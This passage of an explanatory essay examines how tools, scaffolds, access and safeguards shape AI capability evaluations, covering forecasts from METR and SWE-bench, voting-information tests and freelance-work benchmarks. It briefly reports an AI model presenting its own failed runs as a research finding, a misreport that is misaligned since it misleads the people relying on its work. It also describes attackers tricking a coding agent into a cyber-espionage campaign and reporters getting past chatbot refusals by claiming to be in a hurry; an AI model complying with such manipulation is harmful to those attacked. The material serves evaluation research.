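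Redwood also points out that attackers can use any scaffold or training method that someone publishes, and no red team can substitute for the entire machine learning research community. This matters little on the day of the test, because the red team can read the same publications, but it becomes a problem later, when researchers publish methods that the red team didn't have. Redwood proposes repeating the test as methods improve, which only helps if the developer can still restrict the model when the result changes.

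The comparison is much harder when the attacker is a government. Barnett and Thiergart, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a state's resources and specialists. State capabilities are also classified, so evaluators don't know what they have to match. A state might also steal the weights, and evaluators would then lose their advantage. The paper is less concerned about one case, because a capable state may find it easier to do the work itself than to get it from a model no better than its own staff. It adds that this reasoning fails if automation saves enough labour.

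### How limited access holds outside evaluators back

Evaluators from outside the company often have fewer advantages than this argument requires. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to a model:

- Black-box access lets evaluators send the model inputs and read its outputs. It may include the model's written reasoning, or a version without safety training.
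- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it on the evaluators' own data.
- White-box access gives a full view of the internals and much more control over the fine-tuning.

When Charnock and colleagues surveyed company practice in January 2026, outside evaluators often had only black-box access. With that access, they can connect tools to a model but can't train it to use them well, and Toolformer's gains depended on such training. A customer with access to a fine-tuning service could therefore build something the evaluators couldn't. If evaluators have to wait for the public release, the product's safeguards can also hide what the model can do, and usage limits can prevent them from running enough attempts.

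If the company doesn't explain how its scaffold works, evaluators have to design one from scratch. Charnock and colleagues place the scaffold's architecture in their most extensive category of disclosure, because it can be commercially sensitive and might help an attacker if it leaked.

Lack of time may be the most serious limit on evaluators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't build a special scaffold, adapt their methods or rerun failed tests. METR took about a year to develop the scaffolds for its GPT-4 experiment, and Palisade's improvements took weeks. Someone who starts work on the day of release may have months, so a rule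 requiring evaluators to match attackers is hard to meet in a week.

Evaluators can reuse scaffolds from earlier models, which saves most of that time. But an old scaffold may not suit the new model. ARC Prize's standard harness, for example, discarded the reasoning that OpenAI's models had learned to rely on. A low score from a one-week test with a borrowed scaffold is good evidence that a user in a hurry would also get poor results, but a user with more time might do better.

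### What attackers have added in practice

A 2025 espionage campaign is one example of what attackers have added to a deployed product. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers tricked the model into cooperating and built a framework that connected it to outside tools, partly through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80–90% of the campaign and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per operation.

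Anthropic found that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security software and wrote their own code to connect it to the model. A test of the commercial product, Claude Code, with only its standard tools would have measured a different and probably weaker system. A test that allowed any public tool, and competent programmers to connect it, would have represented this attacker fairly well.

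The campaign also weakens the suggestion that a capable state would not bother with AI at this level. This group used it, probably to save time and labour, which is the exception Barnett and Thiergart had allowed for.

The evidence is one company's account of the misuse of its own product, and nobody knows how many break-ins the same people would have managed with the same tools and no model. Anthropic warned that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale, but the case doesn't show that, because the group it caught was well resourced. The model also reported stolen passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results, which a beginner might not have been able to do.

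Anthropic noticed the activity and banned the accounts, which limited how long the attackers could use the model. No company can cut off access this way once a model's weights are public.

Suppose a developer tries to limit misuse by leaving material about cyberattacks out of a model's training data, and later publishes the weights. Until the weights are published, a tester can reasonably assume that attackers will use the model through a monitored service. After that, anyone with enough hardware, skill and time could train the model on the missing material. How much of each they would need is uncertain, because training on the material later may work less well than including it from the start. A tester who wants to say what the model can't do should try such training first, because a score for the model as released doesn't measure what it could do after more training.

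### When the tool does the task itself

Almost any language model that can operate a chess engine will play better than every human, but this doesn't show that the model is good at chess. The same problem arises whenever testers may add any tool, because a strong enough tool will do the task itself and the score will measure the tool rather than the model.

Consider an invented example. An automatic program for finding software flaws solves 40% of a set of tasks. A model without the program solves 10%, and the two together solve 55%. For someone who already owned the program, the model adds

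55 − 40 = 15 points

and for someone who already had the model, the program adds

55 − 10 = 45 points.

These contributions add up to 60 points, not 55, because both include the 5 extra points gained by using the model and the program together. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, averages each one's contribution over the possible orders of adding them. It would give the model 12.5 points and the program 42.5. These sum to 55, but they aren't much use for decisions about a particular person, who either already had the program or didn't.

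The 55% total matters most to the people whose software is under attack, since they suffer the same damage whether the model or the program caused it. The 15 points that the model adds matter to a company deciding whether to withhold it, because the program's owner can solve 40% of the tasks without the model.

However, the 15 points assume an owner who knows how to use the program. Suppose that a novice gets very little out of it alone:

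| Actor (invented figures) | Program alone | Program and model | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Novice | 5% | 50% | 45 points |

The program may do most of the computation in both cases, but the model contributes three times as much to the novice because it supplies the skill the novice lacks. The "program alone" figure must therefore come from a person with the actor's skill. This figure is simple to get for a program that runs at the press of a button, but a debugger needs an operator, so the tester has to run a trial with human participants.

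An easier check is to keep the tools and change the model. In Project Naptime's Buffer Overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always failed when given one attempt with the same tools that GPT-4 Turbo used successfully, so the tools alone can't explain GPT-4 Turbo's success. If both models had scored equally high, the objection would have been right, and we would have learned very little about either model.

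The credit for the factoring records of September 2026 is harder to divide. RSA is an encryption method that depends on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge. The previous public record, set in 2020, was a 250-digit number from the list. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored one with 260 digits. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one with 270 digits, a result he credits in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) to work with Claude.

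*Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's summary of Lu's technical account for the Czech site Root.cz, reports that Lu set the record with a known algorithm and an existing open-source program, CADO-NFS. Cognition's Devin agents helped to move the heaviest calculations onto GPUs (the chips that also run AI models), tune the settings and organise the runs. Lu stressed that this was not a new mathematical attack. Before Lu published the account, Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* had reported that Lu had apparently used no AI.

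The agents may have added nothing on a pass-or-fail measure. Emmanuel Thomé, one of the researchers behind the 2020 record, told Scientific American that factoring the 260-digit number was "certainly feasible" and should take about three times as much computation as the 250-digit one. Anyone willing to pay for the computation could presumably have factored the larger number with existing software.

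The change was in price. The whole computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu valued at about $414,000. Sieving, the stage that collects the numerical relations needed to work out the factors, took 3,813 of those days, and Lu estimated that its practical cost had fallen about tenfold from the previous public state of the art. If sieving had cost ten times as much and everything else had stayed the same, the bill would have been about $3.3 million, which is out of reach for an actor with half a million dollars who could afford the new method.

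This tenfold saving combines the effects of the GPUs, the agents and Lu's own expertise. Nobody repeated the work without the agents, so their share is unknown. The same is true of Weis's record. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, an average of about 1,100 GPUs running at once. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that these machines were idle, which made them cheap for Weis. But few criminals have a thousand spare GPUs, so this configuration belongs in C for a large organisation and probably not for a small gang.

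In other work, the agents helped find the method rather than only speeding up existing software. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the company's agents and cryptographers together found two ways to reduce the cost of attacking an older type of RSA key. The agents' contribution is just as hard to separate from the cryptographers' in this case.

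The factoring records also show why the "tool alone" score can change over time. Once the agents had adapted the software, anyone with a copy, enough hardware and some knowledge of how to run it could factor another number of that size without them. A tester who then measured the improved program by itself would find that the model added much less, because the model's earlier work had become part of the tool.

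## Which tools should a test of a product include?

Most customers use a product with the tools, default instructions, usage limits and safeguards the company has set. Few will spend weeks building a scaffold or rent a thousand GPUs, so a test meant to guide most customers should use the product as deployed. A tester who runs the same model with a longer time limit and no filters is measuring something these customers can't buy.

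A private setup can make a product look worse or better. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that people ask Claude when, where and how to vote. The right answer depends on current rules. When Anthropic tested two models on questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, the models searched the web in 92% and 95% of cases. A tester who ran the same models without a search tool would get answers from old training data and probably count too many errors, while one who added a hand-picked database of election rules would count too few.

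Safeguards matter in the same way as tools. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A Mythos score could mislead a biologist with an ordinary subscription, because Fable might block some of the questions that Mythos answered.

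Buyers also need to know how much time and money an agent takes to achieve its score. An agent that solves 60% of tasks but takes eight hours on each may be a worse purchase than one that solves 50% in ten minutes each. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an index that reports token use, cost and running time beside each coding agent's results.

### One product name, several configurations

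"As deployed" sounds like something a tester could simply look up, but most AI products exist in several configurations on the same day.

Paying customers often get different models and tools from free users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the model for ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers and for developers, and did not list the free version. Free users would therefore have learned very little about their own version from a launch-week test of "ChatGPT" with Astra.

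A company may also put its AI into products that work differently. NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested how AI products handled false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. A single score for a search company's "AI" would hide that difference.

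The developer interface, or API, lets other companies' programs send requests to a model. Testers like it because they can use a script to send thousands of questions, but it may lack the app's instructions, tools and filters. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* found that Claude's chatbot and API gave different answers. By November 2024, Anthropic and Meta had told Proof News that they did not apply their chatbots' election safeguards to their APIs, though both companies may have changed this since.

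An API test can still be an as-deployed test of a product that another organisation builds on the API. If a newspaper builds a voting assistant this way, its readers get the API's behaviour plus whatever the newspaper has added. But it is a mistake to present the API test's result as what people see in the company's own app.

Business customers connect their own documents, databases and software, so two firms with identical subscriptions can have quite different tools. An AI company can also rewrite its app's default instructions overnight without changing the model's name. A tester should therefore record the date, the type of account, the tools that were on and the full replies.

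For a question about the public as a whole, the natural measure is an average over the configurations people actually use. If a share w₁ of users has model m₁ in configuration d₁, and so on up to k, the average score is

w₁ S(m₁, d₁) + … + wₖ S(mₖ, dₖ)

Suppose 80% of users have a free version that answers 80% of questions correctly, and the rest pay for one that answers 95% correctly. The average accuracy across users is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 95 = 83%, so testing only the paid version would overstate it by 12 points. Outsiders seldom know what share of users has each version, and when they don't, it is better to publish a separate score for each.

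### The voting test of 2026

Just before the midterms, companies and researchers disagreed about which tools a test of a product should include. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). The consulting firm Dewey Square Group carried out the research, which put real voters' questions to seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity, and Google's Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews.

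Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that, in the data from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. The error rate was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

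Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had found Claude's API and web answers comparable in a separate internal test.

IFPG's reply makes it less likely that the API explains Claude's poor result, but "comparable" is vague. Two sets of answers can have similar error rates overall and still differ on the questions where a search or a warning banner would have helped. Asking every question through both the API and the product, and publishing an error rate for each, would settle whether the API explains the result.

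The dispute affects the ranking of the products much more than the overall finding. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, and Claude's true error rate were no higher than ChatGPT's, the overall error rate would fall from 13.9% to between 10% and 11%. States United's *AI and Elections*, a separate study, also found that ChatGPT and Google AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions, although AI products were becoming more accurate.

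NPR also ran its own test, in which reporters posed as three New York voters (a liberal, an independent and a conservative) and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. NPR got past most of the refusals by writing that the user was "in a hurry", and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. None recommended candidates to the independent.

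OpenAI responded that the experiment set out to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a sample from late September. These are reasonable objections to any claim about what the typical voter sees. A test of the product as deployed uses the product's own tools and safeguards, but the tester still chooses the questions, and a few scripted conversations can't show how often something happens in ordinary use.

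They are weaker as a defence of the safeguard. Many ordinary users would tell a chatbot they're in a hurry without meaning to get round the safeguard, so NPR's prompts were a fair test of whether the product refuses to recommend candidates.

Anthropic also said it had recently updated the default instructions in its own app, Claude.ai, to improve answers to requests for voting advice, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. The October error rates may therefore no longer describe either product, which is one reason to repeat a test after an update.

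### Freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index

In tests of paid work, it is harder to say which tools an ordinary customer has. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as product designs, animations and floor plans. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

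Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) aimed to measure peak capability in the first round of *Remote Labor Index*. They tuned the prompts and ran models in two general-purpose scaffolds, one using a command line and the other a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects with the command line and 0.8% with the desktop, or about four projects and two, which is too few to show which setup is better. The best agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed 2.5%.

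The organisers later switched to the companies' own coding products and added to them. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists what each model received:

| What the test provided | Could an ordinary customer have it? |
|---|---|
| Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex CLI for OpenAI's | Yes, both are commercial products |
| A tool for operating graphical programs | Yes, with some programming |
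| A Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications | Yes, after installing them |
| Up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful GPU when needed | Yes, by renting the machine |
| High reasoning effort, and $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5) | Yes, at that price |
| A second agent that criticises the work until it is satisfied or the money runs out | Only by building it |

With this setup, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The Center for AI Safety describes the setup as close to how people deploy these models, which is true for a customer who can program and will spend a few days on preparation. Someone who uploads a brief to the Claude app and waits would probably get worse results. The 15.8% is best read as an estimate of what a technically skilled customer could get with a generous budget and a setup designed not to hold the model back.

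The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months also reflects both better models and a better setup. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results but did not publish the size of its effect. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are easier to compare because both ran in Claude Code with a critic, but their budgets differed because Fable 5 costs more per token and needed more money to finish most projects. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, well above any of these scores.

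The budget matters to a buyer for another reason. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable piece of work would have cost

$150 / 0.158 ≈ $950

against an average of about $630 for the human professionals. For Opus 4.8 the figure is about $600. These are upper limits, because many projects probably finished under budget, but they leave out the customer's time spent finding the few good deliverables among the bad ones. Customers couldn't safely hand that job to an AI either. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times as much as the human judges did.

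### Epoch AI's own office work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on the jobs its staff do. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would get. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

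Another organisation could copy most of this. Opening an account for an agent is easy, though writing down everything a new employee learns in the first weeks may take much longer. To reproduce the scores, the organisation would also need the reasoning effort settings, which aren't in Epoch's two newsletter summaries of the round.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this doesn't mean the models completed 65% of the tasks. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had handed it in. In one experiment, Astra set a token budget so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it studied.

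The test may make the products look slightly less useful than they are, because it no longer includes a job that a customer could already hand over to them. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart most of the time, and now partly automates that step.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round of tests with six models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A buyer relying on the index would have had no reason to prefer either for this work.

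A single attempt without help is a good test of whether a product can replace an employee, but many customers plan to supervise the product. They can answer its questions, reject a first draft and ask for another. A test of supervised use should include a supervisor and count their hours.

### Testing in the buyer's own configuration

Companies that sell AI products can object that as-deployed tests undersell them, since many buyers will add tools of their own. The coding product in the earlier example solved 45% of its tasks as sold and 60% with a debugger. If nearly every customer connects a debugger, 45% is a misleading number to publish. If only one in five does, the average customer gets

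0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 60 = 48%

and 60% is the misleading one. The seller can reasonably publish both scores, as long as it also says how much work the debugger took to connect.

As a third choice, large buyers can test the product in the configuration they intend to use, b, which includes the firm's documents, software and security rules, and the instructions its staff will write. The result S(m, b) can't exceed the best the buyer could achieve, but it may be higher or lower than the as-deployed score. For example, a bank might connect useful internal databases but forbid web access, and nobody can tell in advance which change will affect the score more.

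Some public benchmarks come close to such a test. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from private codebases licensed from real businesses with their own billing rules and coding habits. The company ran eight combinations of model and harness and scored 640 attempts, or eight per task for each combination. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code resolved 38.8%. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck, but ten tasks are a small sample, and a buyer's own code may be easier or harder.

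A firm that compares products in its own trial needs more tasks than people might expect. Suppose it tries two products on 50 different past jobs each, and they succeed on 60% and 50%. The standard error of that 10-point difference is about 10 points, so the gap could easily be luck. The firm would need about 190 jobs per product for a gap of that size to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Giving both products the same jobs usually reduces the number needed, because neither can then benefit from an easier set.

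If the seller's engineers spend two weeks adjusting the product for the trial, the result applies to a customer who will keep getting that help. The buyer's staff who will run the product afterwards should set it up using practice jobs, and someone else should grade its results on new jobs.

All this is expensive, and the results mean little to anyone outside the firm. A buyer choosing among twenty products can't build a configuration for each, so it makes sense to use published as-deployed scores to pick two or three to trial.

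## Which tools should a forecast assume?

A buyer can test a product with the tools it has today, but a forecaster has to predict the scores of models and tools that don't exist yet. To measure how fast models are improving, forecasters should keep the configuration the same from year to year, but a forecast of what customers or attackers will be able to do in 2028 also has to account for the tools available then.

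### Fixed tools and the best available tools

A fixed-configuration forecast predicts S(m, c) for future models m while the configuration c stays the same. A best-available forecast predicts S*(m, C), where both the model and the set of possible configurations C change over time.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, has two leaderboards. The full leaderboard accepts any system, from a simple loop to software that makes several attempts and reviews them. The organisers had originally wanted to compare models, so they added a "Bash Only" leaderboard that runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a plain ReAct loop with a command line and no other tools.

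A rise on the full leaderboard could come from better models, better scaffolds or both. In an invented example, the best system scores 40% one year and 70% the next, with a new model m₂ and a new configuration c₂. If the new model scores 55% in the old configuration c₁, the rise splits into two parts:

S(m₂, c₂) − S(m₁, c₁) = [S(m₂, c₁) − S(m₁, c₁)] + [S(m₂, c₂) − S(m₂, c₁)]

30 points = 15 points from the model + 15 points from the configuration

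A list of the best systems contains the 40% and the 70% but usually not the 55%, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the scaffold. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a Princeton University leaderboard that plots each model's best result with any agent, has the same limitation. The split matters because gains from models and scaffolds may not continue at the same rate. If the new scaffold already gives the model everything it needs, the next one may add nothing.

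Newer models can be better at using the same tools. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reviewed samples of failed attempts by GPT-4 and o1, a later model. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures but 2 of o1's 32. A fixed-configuration series counts this improvement as progress in the model, which is reasonable because it came from training.

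The main weakness of a fixed configuration is that it becomes outdated. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records a major upgrade in February 2026 to the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits. Scores improved significantly, which means the old setup had been limiting the models' performance. Epoch re-ran the most important models and removed the older results from its default graph. A forecaster who had extrapolated from those older results would have predicted scores for a setup that few people would still want to use.

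### A forecast for both kinds of agent

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made separate predictions for lightly and strongly elicited agents. They predicted scores in two steps. The first used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The second used the rating to predict the benchmark score:

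rating = a × date + b

score = σ(e × rating + f), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1, and a, b, e and f are constants fitted to past results (the e in the definition of σ is the usual mathematical constant). The first line was fitted only to models that were the best of their time, and the second to all models.

Before using the method, Pimpale and colleagues tested it on 38 older models, fitting it to the earlier ones and predicting the later ones. Its typical error was about 10 percentage points, compared with 12 or 13 for predicting scores directly from the date. A version that replaced the Elo rating with a summary of several benchmark scores did slightly better, but those scores weren't available for all the leading models. The test was a weak check on forecasts a year ahead, because some test periods lasted only two months and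 the benchmarks mostly consisted of questions, not agent tasks.

For light elicitation, they ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. Each attempt could use up to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For strong elicitation, they added the best results on public leaderboards. The difference was already large: Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. They extended both trends:

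| Benchmark | Elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast date for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Light | 54% | January 2028 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Strong | 87% | March 2026 |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | Light | 55% | June 2027 |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | Strong | 66% | December 2026 |

The 95% interval for the March 2026 date ran from October 2025 to September 2027. They also forecast a score of 0.73 in January 2026 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where 1 is the level of a human expert. Their best guess for reaching 1 was December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

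The strong forecast for SWE-bench Verified was fairly accurate. In There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* list, the highest company-reported score from before January 2026 is 80.9%, for Claude Opus 4.5, 6 points below the forecast. insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April, so a model passed 90% within about a month of the predicted date. But Mythos Preview wasn't generally available, and Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced that month, scored 87.6%. A forecast about the models ordinary customers could use would therefore have come true a little later.

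The forecast for light elicitation was much too low. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists Opus 4.5 at 77.8% with mini-SWE-agent, 24 points above the forecast for January. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% in the same plain agent by 1 September 2026, at least 16 months before light elicitation was forecast to reach 90%. Extra tools can't explain the error, because mini-SWE-agent has fewer tools than Pimpale's scaffold. Token use doesn't seem to explain it either, since Opus 5 used about 1.1 million tokens per problem. However, the limit of 50 messages might have cut some attempts short.

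Pimpale and colleagues had expected strong elicitation to add 33 points in January 2026, but the company's score for Opus 4.5 was only about 3 points above the plain agent's. They had warned that their data came mostly from models without the newer training in step-by-step reasoning, and that progress might be faster than they predicted. The newer training probably taught models to plan, check and retry, which elaborate scaffolds had previously made them do. Companies may also have trained their models with this popular benchmark in mind. The strong forecast may therefore have been nearly right partly by luck, because models improved faster than expected while scaffolds added less.

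### How METR handles changes of scaffold

METR's time-horizon series is the best-known attempt to follow AI agents over several years. To calculate a time horizon, Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on most of the tasks and estimated the rest. They then ran each agent about eight times per task and fitted a curve to its successes:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how steeply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracketed term is zero and the probability of success is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that h had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

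METR's time-horizon series varies its setup by model but does not use the best one available. In the original study, most models ran in a basic scaffold with Python and a command line. Kwa and colleagues gave o1 and o1-preview different scaffolds because both seemed to struggle to use tools and respond to feedback. METR now picks a scaffold for each new model on a small set of practice tasks, fixes spurious failures, and then runs the main test. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex among the options.

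This keeps the evaluators' effort roughly similar while the scaffold varies, which is probably fairer than using one scaffold for every model. In preliminary measurements by METR, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so using either scaffold alone would have favoured one of them. But the effort wasn't quite equal, because Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes for the other models.

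In January 2026 METR also replaced Vivaria, the software that ran its tests, with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. To see how much this mattered, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares five models in both systems on the same tasks:

| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | Time horizon in Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
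| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold and prompts suited them, but there was no consistent shift across models. Testing the same models in both systems lets METR join the old series to the new one with some confidence. METR kept its earlier estimates for the oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because they would have needed major changes to the way they call tools. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, but METR attributes the changed estimates mainly to new tasks and random noise, and only a small share to the new software.

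A scaffold that holds every model back by the same factor does little damage to a long-range forecast. If the horizon doubles every D months and a better scaffold would multiply every horizon by k, agents will reach any given horizon earlier by

D × log₂(k)

If the horizon doubles every seven months (D = 7), changing the starting horizon by a factor of two (k = 2) moves the date by seven months. An error in the doubling time matters far more. Kwa and colleagues calculate that, at the past rate, it would take 4.8 years to get from o1's horizon of 39 minutes to one working month. Halving o1's horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

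A change of scaffold can distort the measured doubling time if its benefit grows during the series. Suppose better models double the horizon every 7 months for two years, and better scaffolds add one more doubling spread over the two years. The measured doubling time would be about 5.4 months. At that rate, eight more doublings would take 43 months instead of 56, so the forecast would be more than a year too early if scaffolds brought no further gains.

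METR's comparison suggests that its own scaffolds weren't far behind Claude Code and Codex in early 2026, but a determined user may still be able to get better results. More than 80% of the successful runs in Kwa and colleagues' study cost less than a tenth of what a person would have charged, so a user could pay for several more attempts and still spend less than on hiring someone. METR also warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it would have trouble detecting how much a better scaffold helps the strongest models.

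Some of METR's forecasts include an explicit assumption about tools. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that the model brought no changes in affordances relevant to the risks it was studying. METR then extrapolated the time-horizon trend aggressively over six months and concluded that further development posed low risk if trends held. A new tool released during those months could have undermined that conclusion even if models had improved as the trend predicted.

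### Does a strong setup preview an ordinary one?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests another way to forecast. If two weeks of work on tools and prompts can raise today's model to a certain score, a future model may reach that score without the work. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls experiments that measure such gains a promising and possibly cheap proxy for future capabilities. It presents the idea as an area of interest and gives no checkable forecasts.

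Companies may train models to do what the scaffold did, or build the scaffold into the product. Either way, an ordinary user gets a result that once required an expert.

SWE-bench Verified provides some evidence that newer models in a plain setup can match older models in an elaborate one. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed an elaborate scaffold to score 62.2%. Wizwand lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 68.4% in mini-SWE-agent, a plain setup. The plain setup therefore caught up in roughly a year, and perhaps sooner if another model got there first.

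AISI's own data show that the delay can be longer than one generation of models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the strongest models in a minimal ReAct agent with the strongest complete agents on SWE-bench. The gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, even the newest model in the minimal agent didn't match the best agent built on the previous generation. The gap later narrowed, but AISI can't tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, developers hadn't yet built good ones for the newest models, or the benchmark was running out of hard problems.

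AISI also spent two weeks improving an agent for its cybersecurity tests. With the new agent, the same model scored nearly 10 percentage points higher and needed about 13% as many tokens as with the old one to reach a 25% success rate. AISI could use this result to test its idea properly by recording the improved score and when a later model first matched it with the old agent.

Some results from strong setups may take much longer to become ordinary. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness, far below the 99.9% its predecessor had reached on the adapted one. The two models came out only about two months apart, so later models may still close the gap, but better training may never fully make up for being unable to keep reasoning between moves.

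### Turning a gain into a lead time

The compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an improvement as a multiple of training compute, offers a rough estimate of how long the wait will be. Suppose a tool brings a gain G, and developers multiply the compute they use to train their best models by g each year. After t years, training compute has grown by a factor of gᵗ. Plain models catch up when this equals the gain:

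gᵗ = G, so t = ln(G) / ln(g)

With a gain of 5 and an illustrative g of 4, t = ln 5 / ln 4 = 1.61 / 1.39 ≈ 1.2 years. An evaluator who adds the tool today would see roughly the score that a model without the tool will reach in 14 months.

The answer depends heavily on the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues cite research that puts the doubling time of training compute at between 6 and 10 months, while Pimpale and colleagues use about 9. AISI puts the gains from elicitation at 5 to 20 times the training compute. Together these give a wide range:

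| Training compute doubles every | g | Lead time for a gain of 5 | Lead time for a gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.0 | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
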